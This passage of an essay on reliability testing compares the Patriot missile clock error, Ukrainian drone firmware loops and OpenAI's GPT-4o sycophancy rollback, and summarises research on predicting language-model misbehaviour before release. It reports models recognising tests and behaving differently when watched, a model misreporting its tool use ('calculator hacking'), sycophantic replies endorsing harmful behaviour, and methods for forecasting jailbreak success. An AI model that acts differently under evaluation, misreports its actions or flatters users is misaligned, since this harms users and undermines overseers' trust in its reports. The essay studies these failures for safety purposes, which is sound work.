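If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, N(t) is the square root of t. After 100 hours the system has failed 10 times and is failing about once every 20 hours. After 10,000 hours it has failed 100 times and is failing about once every 200 hours. A hundredfold increase in exposure has cut the failure rate only tenfold, and operators have experienced 90 more failures. Reliability can also grow more slowly. In one of the handbook's examples β is 0.75, so the same increase in exposure would cut the failure rate by only about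 two-thirds.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that often cause failures tend to show up early, and engineers remove them. The remaining faults seldom cause failures, so each takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less. In test data from a command-and-control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th, while the total running time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. The testers had to run the system nearly 12 times as long for a less than fourfold gain in reliability, which is close to the square-root pattern in the example above.

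They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running. That is too long for a test team to wait. An advantage of having many users is that, with 5,000 copies running continuously, each such fault would cause an error about once a year.

Engineers can extend a growth curve into the future only while people keep using the system in much the same way. The Defense Department warns that the model will be inaccurate if the tests don't adequately reflect the missions the system will perform. Repairs must also keep making the system more reliable. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that most growth models either assume perfect repairs or average out the bad ones. They thought this unacceptable for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much a bad repair can reduce its reliability. In some large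 systems with a long history of repairs, the next repair was as likely to make the software worse as to improve it.

A new AI model may need a new curve. Under the handbook's rules, engineers should start one only if the testing environment differs enough to introduce a new set of failures, or if the engineering effort amounts to a new programme. A change to a chatbot's filter probably meets neither condition, but a newly trained model with new skills could well meet both. Retraining can change the model's answer to any prompt, and people will give it tasks they would not have given the old one. The developer keeps its monitoring tools and its experience of how people misuse models, but it has no grounds to assume the new model's failure rate starts where the old one's ended.

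A record of safe releases is weaker evidence than it seems that the next release will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. An observer with no other information should put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, after five models without a disaster, there is a one-in-seven chance that the sixth goes wrong. The formula is too crude for forecasting, because labs know other things about each model. But Littlewood and Strigini thought it was, if anything, optimistic, since it assumes the new product is the same kind of thing as the old ones.

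The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) stresses that reliability also grows through reasonable requirements, design and engineering, so a team does not have to start at the top of the curve.

### When no test is long enough

Regulators of civil aircraft commonly ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

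Testing cannot confirm that software meets this standard. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours before failing. Testers with one copy would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years to see a failure, and testers with 10,000 copies would expect to wait 114 years.

Extrapolating from earlier repairs doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experimental program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed its first few bugs. On that trend, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

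They found one exception, for systems that run slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 16 days. Flight software handles about ten inputs a second, so its engineers can't shorten testing this way. Chatbots are more promising because a lab can run a very large number of conversations at once, limited mainly by the cost of computing and the quality of the conversations.

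Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is faithful and whether engineers can trust the program that judges the results. They also objected to readers who had taken their original paper to set one numerical limit for all software, because what engineers can establish depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is more optimistic about the easier cases, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify the reliability of some software, though probably not all. Where this is possible, engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk.

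### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In July 2026 OpenAI published a way to get much of this exposure before a release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply, which no user received. For example, if someone had asked GPT-5.2 for a recipe, then a shopping list, then the cost, the researchers might keep everything up to the request for the list and have GPT-5.4 write it. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool, and an automated audit looked for new kinds.

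The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Most of the forecasts were retrospective. The researchers revised their GPT-5.4 predictions after the release but before looking at the results, so these predictions are a fairer test than the others, though not quite forecasts made before launch.

The first test was whether each method could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with the new model. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of prohibited content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, collected from conversations in which models had misbehaved, did so in 7 (54%).

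Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. None of the models had produced any in response to those prompts, so the tests didn't indicate whether the rate would rise or fall. In real use, it rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Thirteen cases are not many, but the larger sample of ordinary use revealed a rare failure that the challenging prompts had missed.

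Predicting the actual rates was harder. A simple forecast is that every rate will stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but it did no better on the overall measure that the researchers had chosen in advance. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of those. That is encouraging, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

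The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. In a billion replies, that would be 352,000 cases instead of 17,000. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11 per 100,000 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

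Williams and colleagues trace most of this error to differences between their simulated environment and the real ChatGPT. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the environment, their largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Littlewood and Strigini described this difficulty in 2011, writing that long simulated tests depend on a trustworthy simulation. Williams and colleagues believe they have since fixed the main cause.

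The method was better at revealing that calculator hacking existed. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of simulated replies would have caught it before that model's release. This is only one example, and the fault was fairly common.

Agents that use tools are harder to replay. A coding agent may edit files and send network requests, and an unreleased model that did this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, OpenAI had a second model imitate the tools. This model had access to a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses. A third model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model had no access to the code or records, the rate was 11.6%.

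Outside researchers can learn much less than a developer with its own recent records, because the public chat data available to them are old or too heavily aggregated, as Strauss and colleagues complain. When Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method picked the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. An independent auditor could still learn something from this.

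### What an audit of 700,000 conversations can miss

After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers also audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They had calculated that the audit should catch any misbehaviour that occurs at least once in about 35,000 conversations.

The rule of three would give a much lower threshold, about 1 in 233,000. But it requires a failure to occur only once, and an auditor may easily overlook one odd reply among hundreds of thousands. Williams and colleagues therefore assumed that the audit would notice any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds of behaviour. A behaviour exactly at their threshold would occur about 20 times in the sample on average, with about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times.

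In a billion conversations, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur about 28,600 times. A developer could probably tolerate that many instances of an irritating habit, but 28,600 cases of a model encouraging suicidal users to harm themselves would be a catastrophe, and the audit could have failed to detect the behaviour. To calculate the threshold, the researchers also assumed, without proving it, that the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs ten times. Because the audit took place after release, OpenAI could learn from it what users were probably not facing, but it could not protect them at launch.

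Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it there is about 10%, but it would happen around 100 times in a billion conversations.

More data would not solve every problem either. Old conversations contain few of the requests that users will make only because the new model can do more. Each replay also covers a single reply, so it may miss harm that builds up over several exchanges. However, early experiments with longer replays did not noticeably improve the estimates.

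### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a missile, a language model may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use. If it does, the usual statistics for estimating failure rates from tests no longer apply.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. The tests were recognizable largely by their format, for instance when the prompt looked like an exam question or asked for a file called "solution.py".

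A model that recognises a test might still behave as usual, so the researchers also checked the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote out while it worked. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how its work was being overseen in 62% and 76% of samples from two groups of alignment evaluations, which look for behaviour such as scheming and cheating, compared with 0.12% of samples from real use. A monitoring model also judged that such reasoning affected GPT-5.2's decisions more often in these evaluations than in the replayed conversations.

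None of this shows how much worse the model would have behaved if it had not suspected a test. But a clean result may show only how the model behaves when it believes someone is checking. Three million results of this kind would not help, because the rule of three would then bound only how often the model fails when it recognises a test.

Replayed conversations were written by real users, so they avoid most of these cues. On all three measures, GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test in replayed conversations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. But some of these measurements depend on reading the model's reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

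### Forecasting a failure that no test has produced

A replay can count only the failures that happen during it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict failures that had not yet happened in any test.

A prompt that a model almost always refuses may still work occasionally. If someone sends the same prompt 10,000 times and gets a harmful answer twice, the prompt has about a 1-in-5,000 chance of success. A tester who sends it once will almost certainly see a refusal and learn little. Measuring the probability shows how close the model is to failing, and lets the tester compare prompts that would all have passed a single trial.

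The most effective prompt in a set of 1,000 is likely to be more dangerous than the most effective in a set of 100, and Jones and colleagues found that this increase is fairly regular. If the most effective prompt in a set has a 1 in 10ᵏ chance of success, k tends to shrink by the same proportion each time the set grows tenfold. For example, if the best prompt in 100 works once in 10⁶ attempts and the best in 1,000 works once in 10⁵, k has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5, and should shrink to about 4.2 for 10,000 prompts and 3.5 for 100,000. A tester who has tried only 1,000 prompts can therefore estimate that the best of 100,000 would work about once in 3,000 attempts.

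The researchers tested this on Claude models with prompts asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the most effective of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That margin is wide, but a developer could still tell whether a risk is closer to one in a thousand or one in a billion. Across a broader range of set sizes, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates matter most because they could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

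Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk can be high even if no single prompt works reliably. If each of 100,000 different prompts has a 1-in-100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, an attacker who tries each one once has about a 63% chance of getting at least one such answer.

The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set. Extending them to billions of prompts goes beyond what the researchers could check, because generating that many would cost too much. They also assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Attackers will deliberately break that assumption by changing their prompts until something works.

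Jones's method also requires the tester to know which behaviour to look for, so it could not have discovered calculator hacking. The audit of replayed conversations could discover it, but the replay's estimate of how common it would be was badly wrong. A lab could reasonably use the audit to find new kinds of failure and Jones's forecast to estimate how often the most dangerous of them would occur.

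### Which failures use finds well

Public use readily exposes failures that are common, mild and easy to see. If a chatbot that has a million conversations a day gets the date wrong in one in 10,000, it will make 100 mistakes a day. Some users will notice and complain, probably within hours, and the worst that happens to most of them is a missed appointment. But a replay of 100,000 old conversations would almost certainly have found this failure too. The best case for learning from the public is therefore limited to mild, visible failures that are too rare for a simulation to catch or that depend on new ways of using the model.

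Use will eventually reveal a severe failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, but only after it has happened. Even after 10 million conversations without a death, the death rate could still be 3 in 10 million, which would mean 300 deaths in a billion conversations.

A delay between a failure and its visible harm does damage even when the failure is not especially rare. "Emotional reliance", OpenAI's category for replies that encourage a user to depend on the model in a harmful way, occurred in 32 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. Someone who slowly withdraws from friends may never object to any particular reply, so a million users could experience this without producing a clear complaint. The number of people harmed also grows during the delay. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, the public has 10 million conversations a day, and the harm takes 90 days to show,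 the failure will affect about 900 people before the first of them can report it.

Developers have to search deliberately for rare and severe failures. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the estimated rate for the oversampling. Stress tests and attacks by hired experts can also produce a failure that ordinary users would trigger only once in many millions of conversations, although these methods may not show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

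Another option, which Littlewood and Strigini recommended in 1993, is to design systems so that nobody has to rely on nearly perfect software. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater safety had to have separate protection. Two safeguards that each fail once in 10,000 demands would both fail only once in 100 million if their failures were independent. But in experiments, programs written by separate teams for the same task failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. A developer who uses one language model to check another should expect the same problem, especially if both were trained on similar data.

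## How a failure seen in use becomes a fix

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot missile battery guarding the nearby air base never fired at it, because of an error in the software that tracked targets. Two weeks before the attack, the US Army had received data revealing the error. It released a correction five days later, but the correction did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack.

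A Patriot with this error would lose track of Scuds whenever it ran for about 20 hours without a restart, so the failure was much easier to reproduce than a dangerous answer that a chatbot gives once in a million conversations. People noticed the fault through real use, but that did not help the soldiers in the barracks.

### The steps of the loop

The feedback loop from a failure to a working correction has seven steps:

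1. Exposure: someone uses the system in the conditions that trigger the failure.
2. Recording: an instrument, a log or a witness preserves what happened.
3. Recognition: someone who sees the record realises that it shows a serious failure.
4. Diagnosis: engineers find the cause and work out when the failure will happen again.
5. Repair: they change the system or the instructions for using it.
6. Testing of the repair: they check that the change works and has not broken anything else.
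7. Distribution: the change reaches every copy of the system.

A loop can stop at any of these steps. By 2023 a Russian firm, Gagaring Laboratories, had developed an encrypted radio link for drones. According to Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler (2026), in *Speed and Risk*, the Russian military's procurement authorities at first derided it. Most crews never received the link, and the military kept relying on drones with badly configured civilian radios, which Ukrainian forces learned to deceive and disable.

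Developers can sometimes protect users before they have a fix, with a warning, a restart or a rollback. These stopgaps require someone to recognise the failure but not to understand its cause.

### The Patriot's clock

Engineers designed the Patriot to operate in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. To avoid detection, a battery would run for only a few hours in one place before moving. In the Gulf War, crews generally kept batteries in fixed positions and used them against Scuds, which flew at about five times the speed of sound. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains what went wrong.

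When a Patriot's radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. It then processes signals only from an area around that point, called the range gate. An object inside the gate confirms the track. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer filters out the signals that would have shown the missile.

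The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, and the computer could store only the first 23 after the point. As the computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), worked out, this made the converted time too short by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After T seconds of running, the error was therefore T × 2⁻²⁰ seconds. GAO listed the resulting shift in the range gate:

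| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

### Two weeks in February

The Patriot had no built-in data recorder. American commanders had portable ones but chose not to use them, because they believed a recorder could shut the system down unexpectedly. That was a reasonable fear for a crew waiting for a missile attack. Israeli commanders used the recorders anyway, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received their data, which showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Without those recordings, the Army might have had no clear evidence of the fault until Dhahran.

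Officials at the office told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. A shift of 20% in eight hours is 2.5% an hour, so a battery would lose its targets after 50 ÷ 2.5 = 20 hours. The officials never made this calculation from the Israeli data.

They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They could have checked this by asking the crews. They confirmed the loss of accuracy, corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. They did not define "very long" because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose its targets.

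A crew could do little with this warning. A commander might have wondered whether 12 hours was very long, or 50, and the promise of new software made it seem safe to wait. The software took ten days to arrive because the Army had to arrange air and ground transport in a war zone. When the Scud came, the battery at the air base had been running for more than 100 hours, which was five times the limit, though nobody had calculated that limit. So its crew had last restarted it no later than about 21 February, the day of the warning.

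Restarting a Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds and set its clock back to zero. Three evenly spaced restarts a day would have limited the running time to eight hours, with at most four and a half minutes of downtime a day. Six batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and seaports, so they could have restarted at different times. On 12 February, the Army could have instructed them to do this without waiting for the corrected software.

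The Jewish Telegraphic Agency, citing the Israeli newspaper Ma'ariv, reported that the State Department's inspector general had concluded the military might have averted the deaths by acting sooner on the Israeli warnings. A restart would have allowed the battery to track the missile and fire at it, but might not have saved the soldiers, since Skeel noted serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds.

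### How an earlier repair made the error dangerous

According to Skeel, the clock error should have been harmless. To predict where a missile will be, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If both pulse times contain nearly the same error, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of it. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, during which a Scud travels less than two millimetres.

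Programmers removed this protection by accident when they adapted the software for Scuds. They added a more accurate way of converting clock time but did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed it. The computer then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the whole accumulated error went into the prediction. Skeel did not name his sources for this account, and GAO's audit contains nothing about it. But the account does explain how an error of one part in a million could move the range gate by hundreds of metres.

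The project office changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict as it learned more about Scuds. If Skeel is right, one of those improvements made an old flaw dangerous, so the Army's feedback loop helped cause the failure. Littlewood and Strigini warned of this risk when they objected to reliability models that assume perfect repairs. Testers could have found the problem by running the modified system for a day and then giving it a simulated Scud to track. The Army ran an endurance test only after the deaths at Dhahran.

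A team testing a repair needs to check whether the original failure is gone, as OpenAI did when it replayed old episodes with its long-running model, and whether the repair has caused a new failure. The new failure may occur in conditions that nobody thought to test because the old version handled them well.

### Drone radios in Ukraine

Small attack drones in Ukraine depend on a weak radio signal from their pilot, which a Russian jammer near the target can easily drown out. Until 2024, jamming brought down large numbers of Ukrainian drones. That spring, Ukrainian engineers began distributing new firmware, the basic software that runs inside a device, for the drones' radio receivers and flight controllers. It encrypted the control signal and changed channels automatically when one was jammed. Schwennesen and colleagues report that the drones stopped falling, and that the Russians began jamming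 the video that pilots used for steering instead.

Ukrainian firms responded by moving the video to much higher frequencies, where satellite signals made it harder to recognise, and by selling relay drones that kept jamming away from the pilot's station. The Russians also recovered the control firmware and worked on using it themselves. Schwennesen, who has received a medal from Ukraine's parliament, admires this system, but the article describes its faults in detail.

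Most steps of the loop are short here. A pilot who loses a drone to jamming usually knows within seconds that something has gone wrong. The engineer may belong to the pilot's unit or be in a group chat with its members. The new firmware runs on the civilian parts that soldiers already have, so they can load it themselves and find out on the next flight whether it works.

Published figures for the speed of the loop range from a week to six months, partly because they measure different things. The six-month average in *Speed and Risk* comes from the head of one company that makes uncrewed boats and submarines. The weekly figure is from Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the drone maker TAF Industries, who was defending his industry after the head of the German arms company Rheinmetall compared it to playing with Lego. Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, Oleksii Vyskub, said in Business Insider's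 *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons* (2026) that manufacturers often updated their drones every three months. All three could be right, since changing a radio setting takes less time than redesigning a boat.

The Strategist, an Australian policy site, instead reports that the time new battlefield technology stayed in service fell from about seven months in 2022 to four to six weeks in early 2025. Unlike the Patriot's clock, these drones face an enemy who is trying to undo the repair. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Congress that Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, at first hit about 70% of its targets in Ukraine but only 6% six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. In *Too Critical to Fail*, Patt (2024) credits this and his other Ukrainian examples to Jack Watling of the British defence institute RUSI.

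Suppose a weapon works well for six weeks after each update and then hardly at all. If its maker needs 26 weeks to produce the next update, the weapon works well 23% of the time. Halving the cycle to 13 weeks doubles this to 46%. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* reports that Russia is also learning, by testing improvised changes to its long-range attack drones in combat and standardising the successful ones within weeks.

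Units that can reprogram their own drones reach about 50% effectiveness, according to Patt, while those that depend on companies and longer supply chains struggle to reach 20%. Faster updates probably explain part of this gap. But units with their own programmers may also have better pilots or equipment, so the figures do not show how much another unit would gain by hiring a programmer.

### What the fast loop skips

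Soldiers sometimes modify a drone just before using it, so nobody else reviews the change. Schwennesen and colleagues found that crews often could not tell why a system was behaving badly. A Russian jammer, a friendly jammer or a faulty part may cause a lost signal, and a crew that guesses wrong will repair something that was working. After-action reviews could help tell these causes apart, but they have not kept up with the pace of change.

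When workshops could not reliably get imported parts, they made substitutes on 3D printers, and crews reported significant failure rates. Conditions have since improved as supplies became steadier. A next-day test flight can show whether a drone still flies, but it would probably not reveal a part that breaks on one flight in fifty.

Combat video can also mislead. Dramatic footage from Ukraine's long-range strike drones has circulated widely, but RUSI estimated in December 2025 that fewer than 10% of Ukrainian strike munitions reached their targets. An engineer who relied mainly on such footage would see few of the failures that most needed attention.

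Even in Ukraine, the last step can be slow. A volunteer group told The Strategist that in early 2023 it had invented a mobile workshop for repairing drones, then spent nine months getting the workshop certified, even though the group had written the certification criteria itself.

### Western drones at the front

In July 2025 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's hub for defence technology, opened this loop to foreign companies through a scheme called "Test in Ukraine". According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine invites foreign arms manufacturers to test their weapons*, a company would send its product, train the users online and wait for Ukrainian forces to report back. The government site Digital State reported that the German arms maker Diehl was the first participant. By May 2026 hundreds of companies had applied and dozens were testing. Airbus (2026) announced in July that it would bring its technology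 into the scheme.

Companies with a permit can have a product evaluated at a proving ground in near-combat conditions, and Brave1 then connects them with experienced soldiers. Some also receive data from the front. Occam Industries, a British start-up, had AI software that worked in early tests, but the European-made equipment carrying it was poorly suited to the front. Brave1 introduced the company to Ukrainian manufacturers, and its software now runs on their drones. Business Insider reports that companies can also advertise their products as tested in Ukraine. They can do this whether or not they have fixed the problems the tests found.

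The scheme gives a company exposure and a record of what happened, but the company still has to diagnose and repair its own product. Vyskub said he could think of only one Western company that was ready to match Ukraine's pace. He recommended that the others keep full-time staff in the country, because a written report about last month's jamming may be out of date by the time engineers act on it.

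The American company Anduril learned about jamming before the scheme existed, when the 40 or so Ghost reconnaissance drones it sent early in the war struggled against Russian electronic warfare. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming would affect flights (*U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*). Anduril's spokesperson replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming, and that a new model, Ghost X, had reached the front in December 2023 with that year's lessons built in. The company sent engineers to work beside Ukrainian units and redesigned the drone based on their feedback, according to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

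This feedback loop works, though it is slower than changing firmware in the field. But fixing one fault gives little assurance about others. In January 2025, a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an exercise in Germany. Anduril traced the crash to a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed.

The record of the HX-2, an AI-guided strike drone from the German company Helsing, is harder to interpret. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Ukraine had paused further orders after take-off problems in frontline tests, and that some of the planned AI components were missing (cited in Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026, *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*). Helsing disputed the report, saying that Ukraine had approved the drone for frontline use and that military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya had produced hit rates close to 100%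 (Defence Industry Europe, *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*).

In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a reporter with a Ukrainian crew saw an HX-2's motor fail to start. The drone took off on a later attempt, but the crew abandoned the mission when clouds made navigation difficult. The drone hit a truck on the next mission, which the reporter did not join. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment. If so, the hit rates from test ranges can't substitute for results at the front, because Helsing was still adapting the drone to the jamming it would meet in the war.

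The crew had a support chat with Helsing and expected its staff to visit. The unit's senior sergeant told DW that an earlier Helsing model, the HF-1, had also done badly at first but hit more than half its targets in the Pokrovsk area after the company acted on feedback. He was willing to keep using the HX-2. This is encouraging evidence from one unit, but outsiders cannot check it against results elsewhere because Ukraine restricts information on how effective its weapons are.

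### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was much too agreeable, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, besides flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

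Before the release, OpenAI had run its standard test sets, checked the model for safety, asked experienced staff to talk to it and let a small number of users try it. The model generally did well on the test sets, and the users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, so an overly supportive reply to a well-meaning person could easily pass. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on the model, but its release process included no test for sycophancy.

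Some experienced staff said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's vague worry was enough reason to hold back an update with good numbers. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

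The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

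The rollback protected users before OpenAI fully understood the cause. OpenAI first blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April. By 2 May it had a more complicated explanation. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they seemed to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check during training. If OpenAI had waited for this explanation before rolling back the update, the faulty version would have stayed in use for several more days.

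OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking its release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle, but it now promised to tell users about even small changes. This helps users recognise a problem, because those who know the model changed on Friday can connect its odd behaviour on Saturday with the update.

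OpenAI made these promises about process within a week of an embarrassing failure. Some evidence suggests that it followed through on measurement. Williams and colleagues reported in their study of replayed conversations that by 2026 OpenAI's researchers could estimate how often GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance. A harder test of the other promise would be whether OpenAI holds back a release because its testers are uneasy, even when users are enthusiastic.

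### When users approve of the failure

A Patriot crew would not have approved of a range gate that moved away from a missile, but ChatGPT's users did approve of the faulty model, at least briefly. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it then relied partly on ratings and preferences to judge the result. If users tend to reward agreement, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and testing on their ratings makes this look like an improvement.

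Suppose testers collect 1,000 ratings for each version, and in 20 of those conversations the user wants support for a dangerous plan. Five of those 20 users give a thumbs-up when the old version disagrees with them, and 18 do when the new version agrees. The 13 extra approvals raise the new version's overall score by 1.3 percentage points, even though they are for its most harmful replies. A larger trial would only measure this false improvement more precisely.

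OpenAI could have seen the problem by having someone other than the user judge those conversations. Some of its staff in effect did this when they said the model felt wrong. Their objection was imprecise, but it was more informative than another thousand ratings because it didn't depend on users' approval.

Ratings are still useful for finding many faults. A user who gets broken code will probably give a thumbs-down, and OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually meant something had gone wrong. In the last week of April, enough people complained about the absurd flattery for OpenAI to act within days, but users who welcomed the model's support for a bad decision had much less reason to complain.

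### Where each loop lost time

| Step | Patriot, 1991 | Ukrainian drone radios, from 2024 | GPT-4o, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Crews ran batteries for days instead of hours | Crews flew many drones into jamming | ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users |
| Recording | Israeli crews used recorders; American commanders declined them | Pilots saw their signals fail | OpenAI collected ratings, usage data and complaints |
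| Recognition | Officials saw the shift on 11 February but thought it unusual | Usually immediate | Some testers were uneasy before release; OpenAI was sure by Sunday |
| Diagnosis | Officials found the cause but not the safe running time | Often uncertain | Continued after the rollback |
| Repair | Corrected software on 16 February | New firmware for existing parts | New system prompt, then the previous version |
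| Testing of the repair | Endurance test after the deaths | The next flights | Users already had experience of the previous version |
| Distribution | Ten days | Soldiers loaded it themselves | About 24 hours |

If the Army had been able to send software over a network, it could have delivered the correction on 16 February, nine days before the attack. Slow distribution was therefore a cause of the failure at Dhahran. But the Army could already send messages quickly. It sent no instruction to restart every eight hours because officials had not recognised how serious the Israeli data were.

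OpenAI made a similar mistake before its release. Both organisations already had an accurate sign of trouble from a few observers, so neither needed more exposure to learn that something was wrong. The Army gave its sign too little weight because it assumed that other crews were different, and OpenAI did so because it thought its users' ratings were more representative.

Fast distribution helped OpenAI limit the damage only after it had recognised the fault. An instant rollback on Monday would have saved one day. If users had taken 90 days to notice the problem, it would still have saved only one day, and the model would have given harmful support throughout those 90 days. Fast distribution also spreads faults quickly, since OpenAI took only about a day to give everyone the faulty version.

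A milder version of the April update might well have lasted that long, because it would have pleased users for the same reasons without the ridiculous flattery that drew attention. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, so the rollback returned users to a model that had already caused some concern at the company.

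## Who bears the risk, and whether they agreed to it

Even when a developer repairs a fault quickly, someone has to encounter it first. Soldiers in a barracks did at Dhahran, as did ChatGPT users in April 2025, whom OpenAI had not told about the new model. Neither group chose when the system was released. Defenders of testing in use usually answer that such people are better off with the system than without it. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether they knew of the danger, could have refused it, or will be compensated if it harms them.

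### Transferred, shared and accepted risk

A developer transfers a risk when it could have reduced the risk but instead leaves users or third parties to bear it. If no reasonable amount of work would have revealed a fault, the user still suffers from it, but the developer has not transferred the risk.

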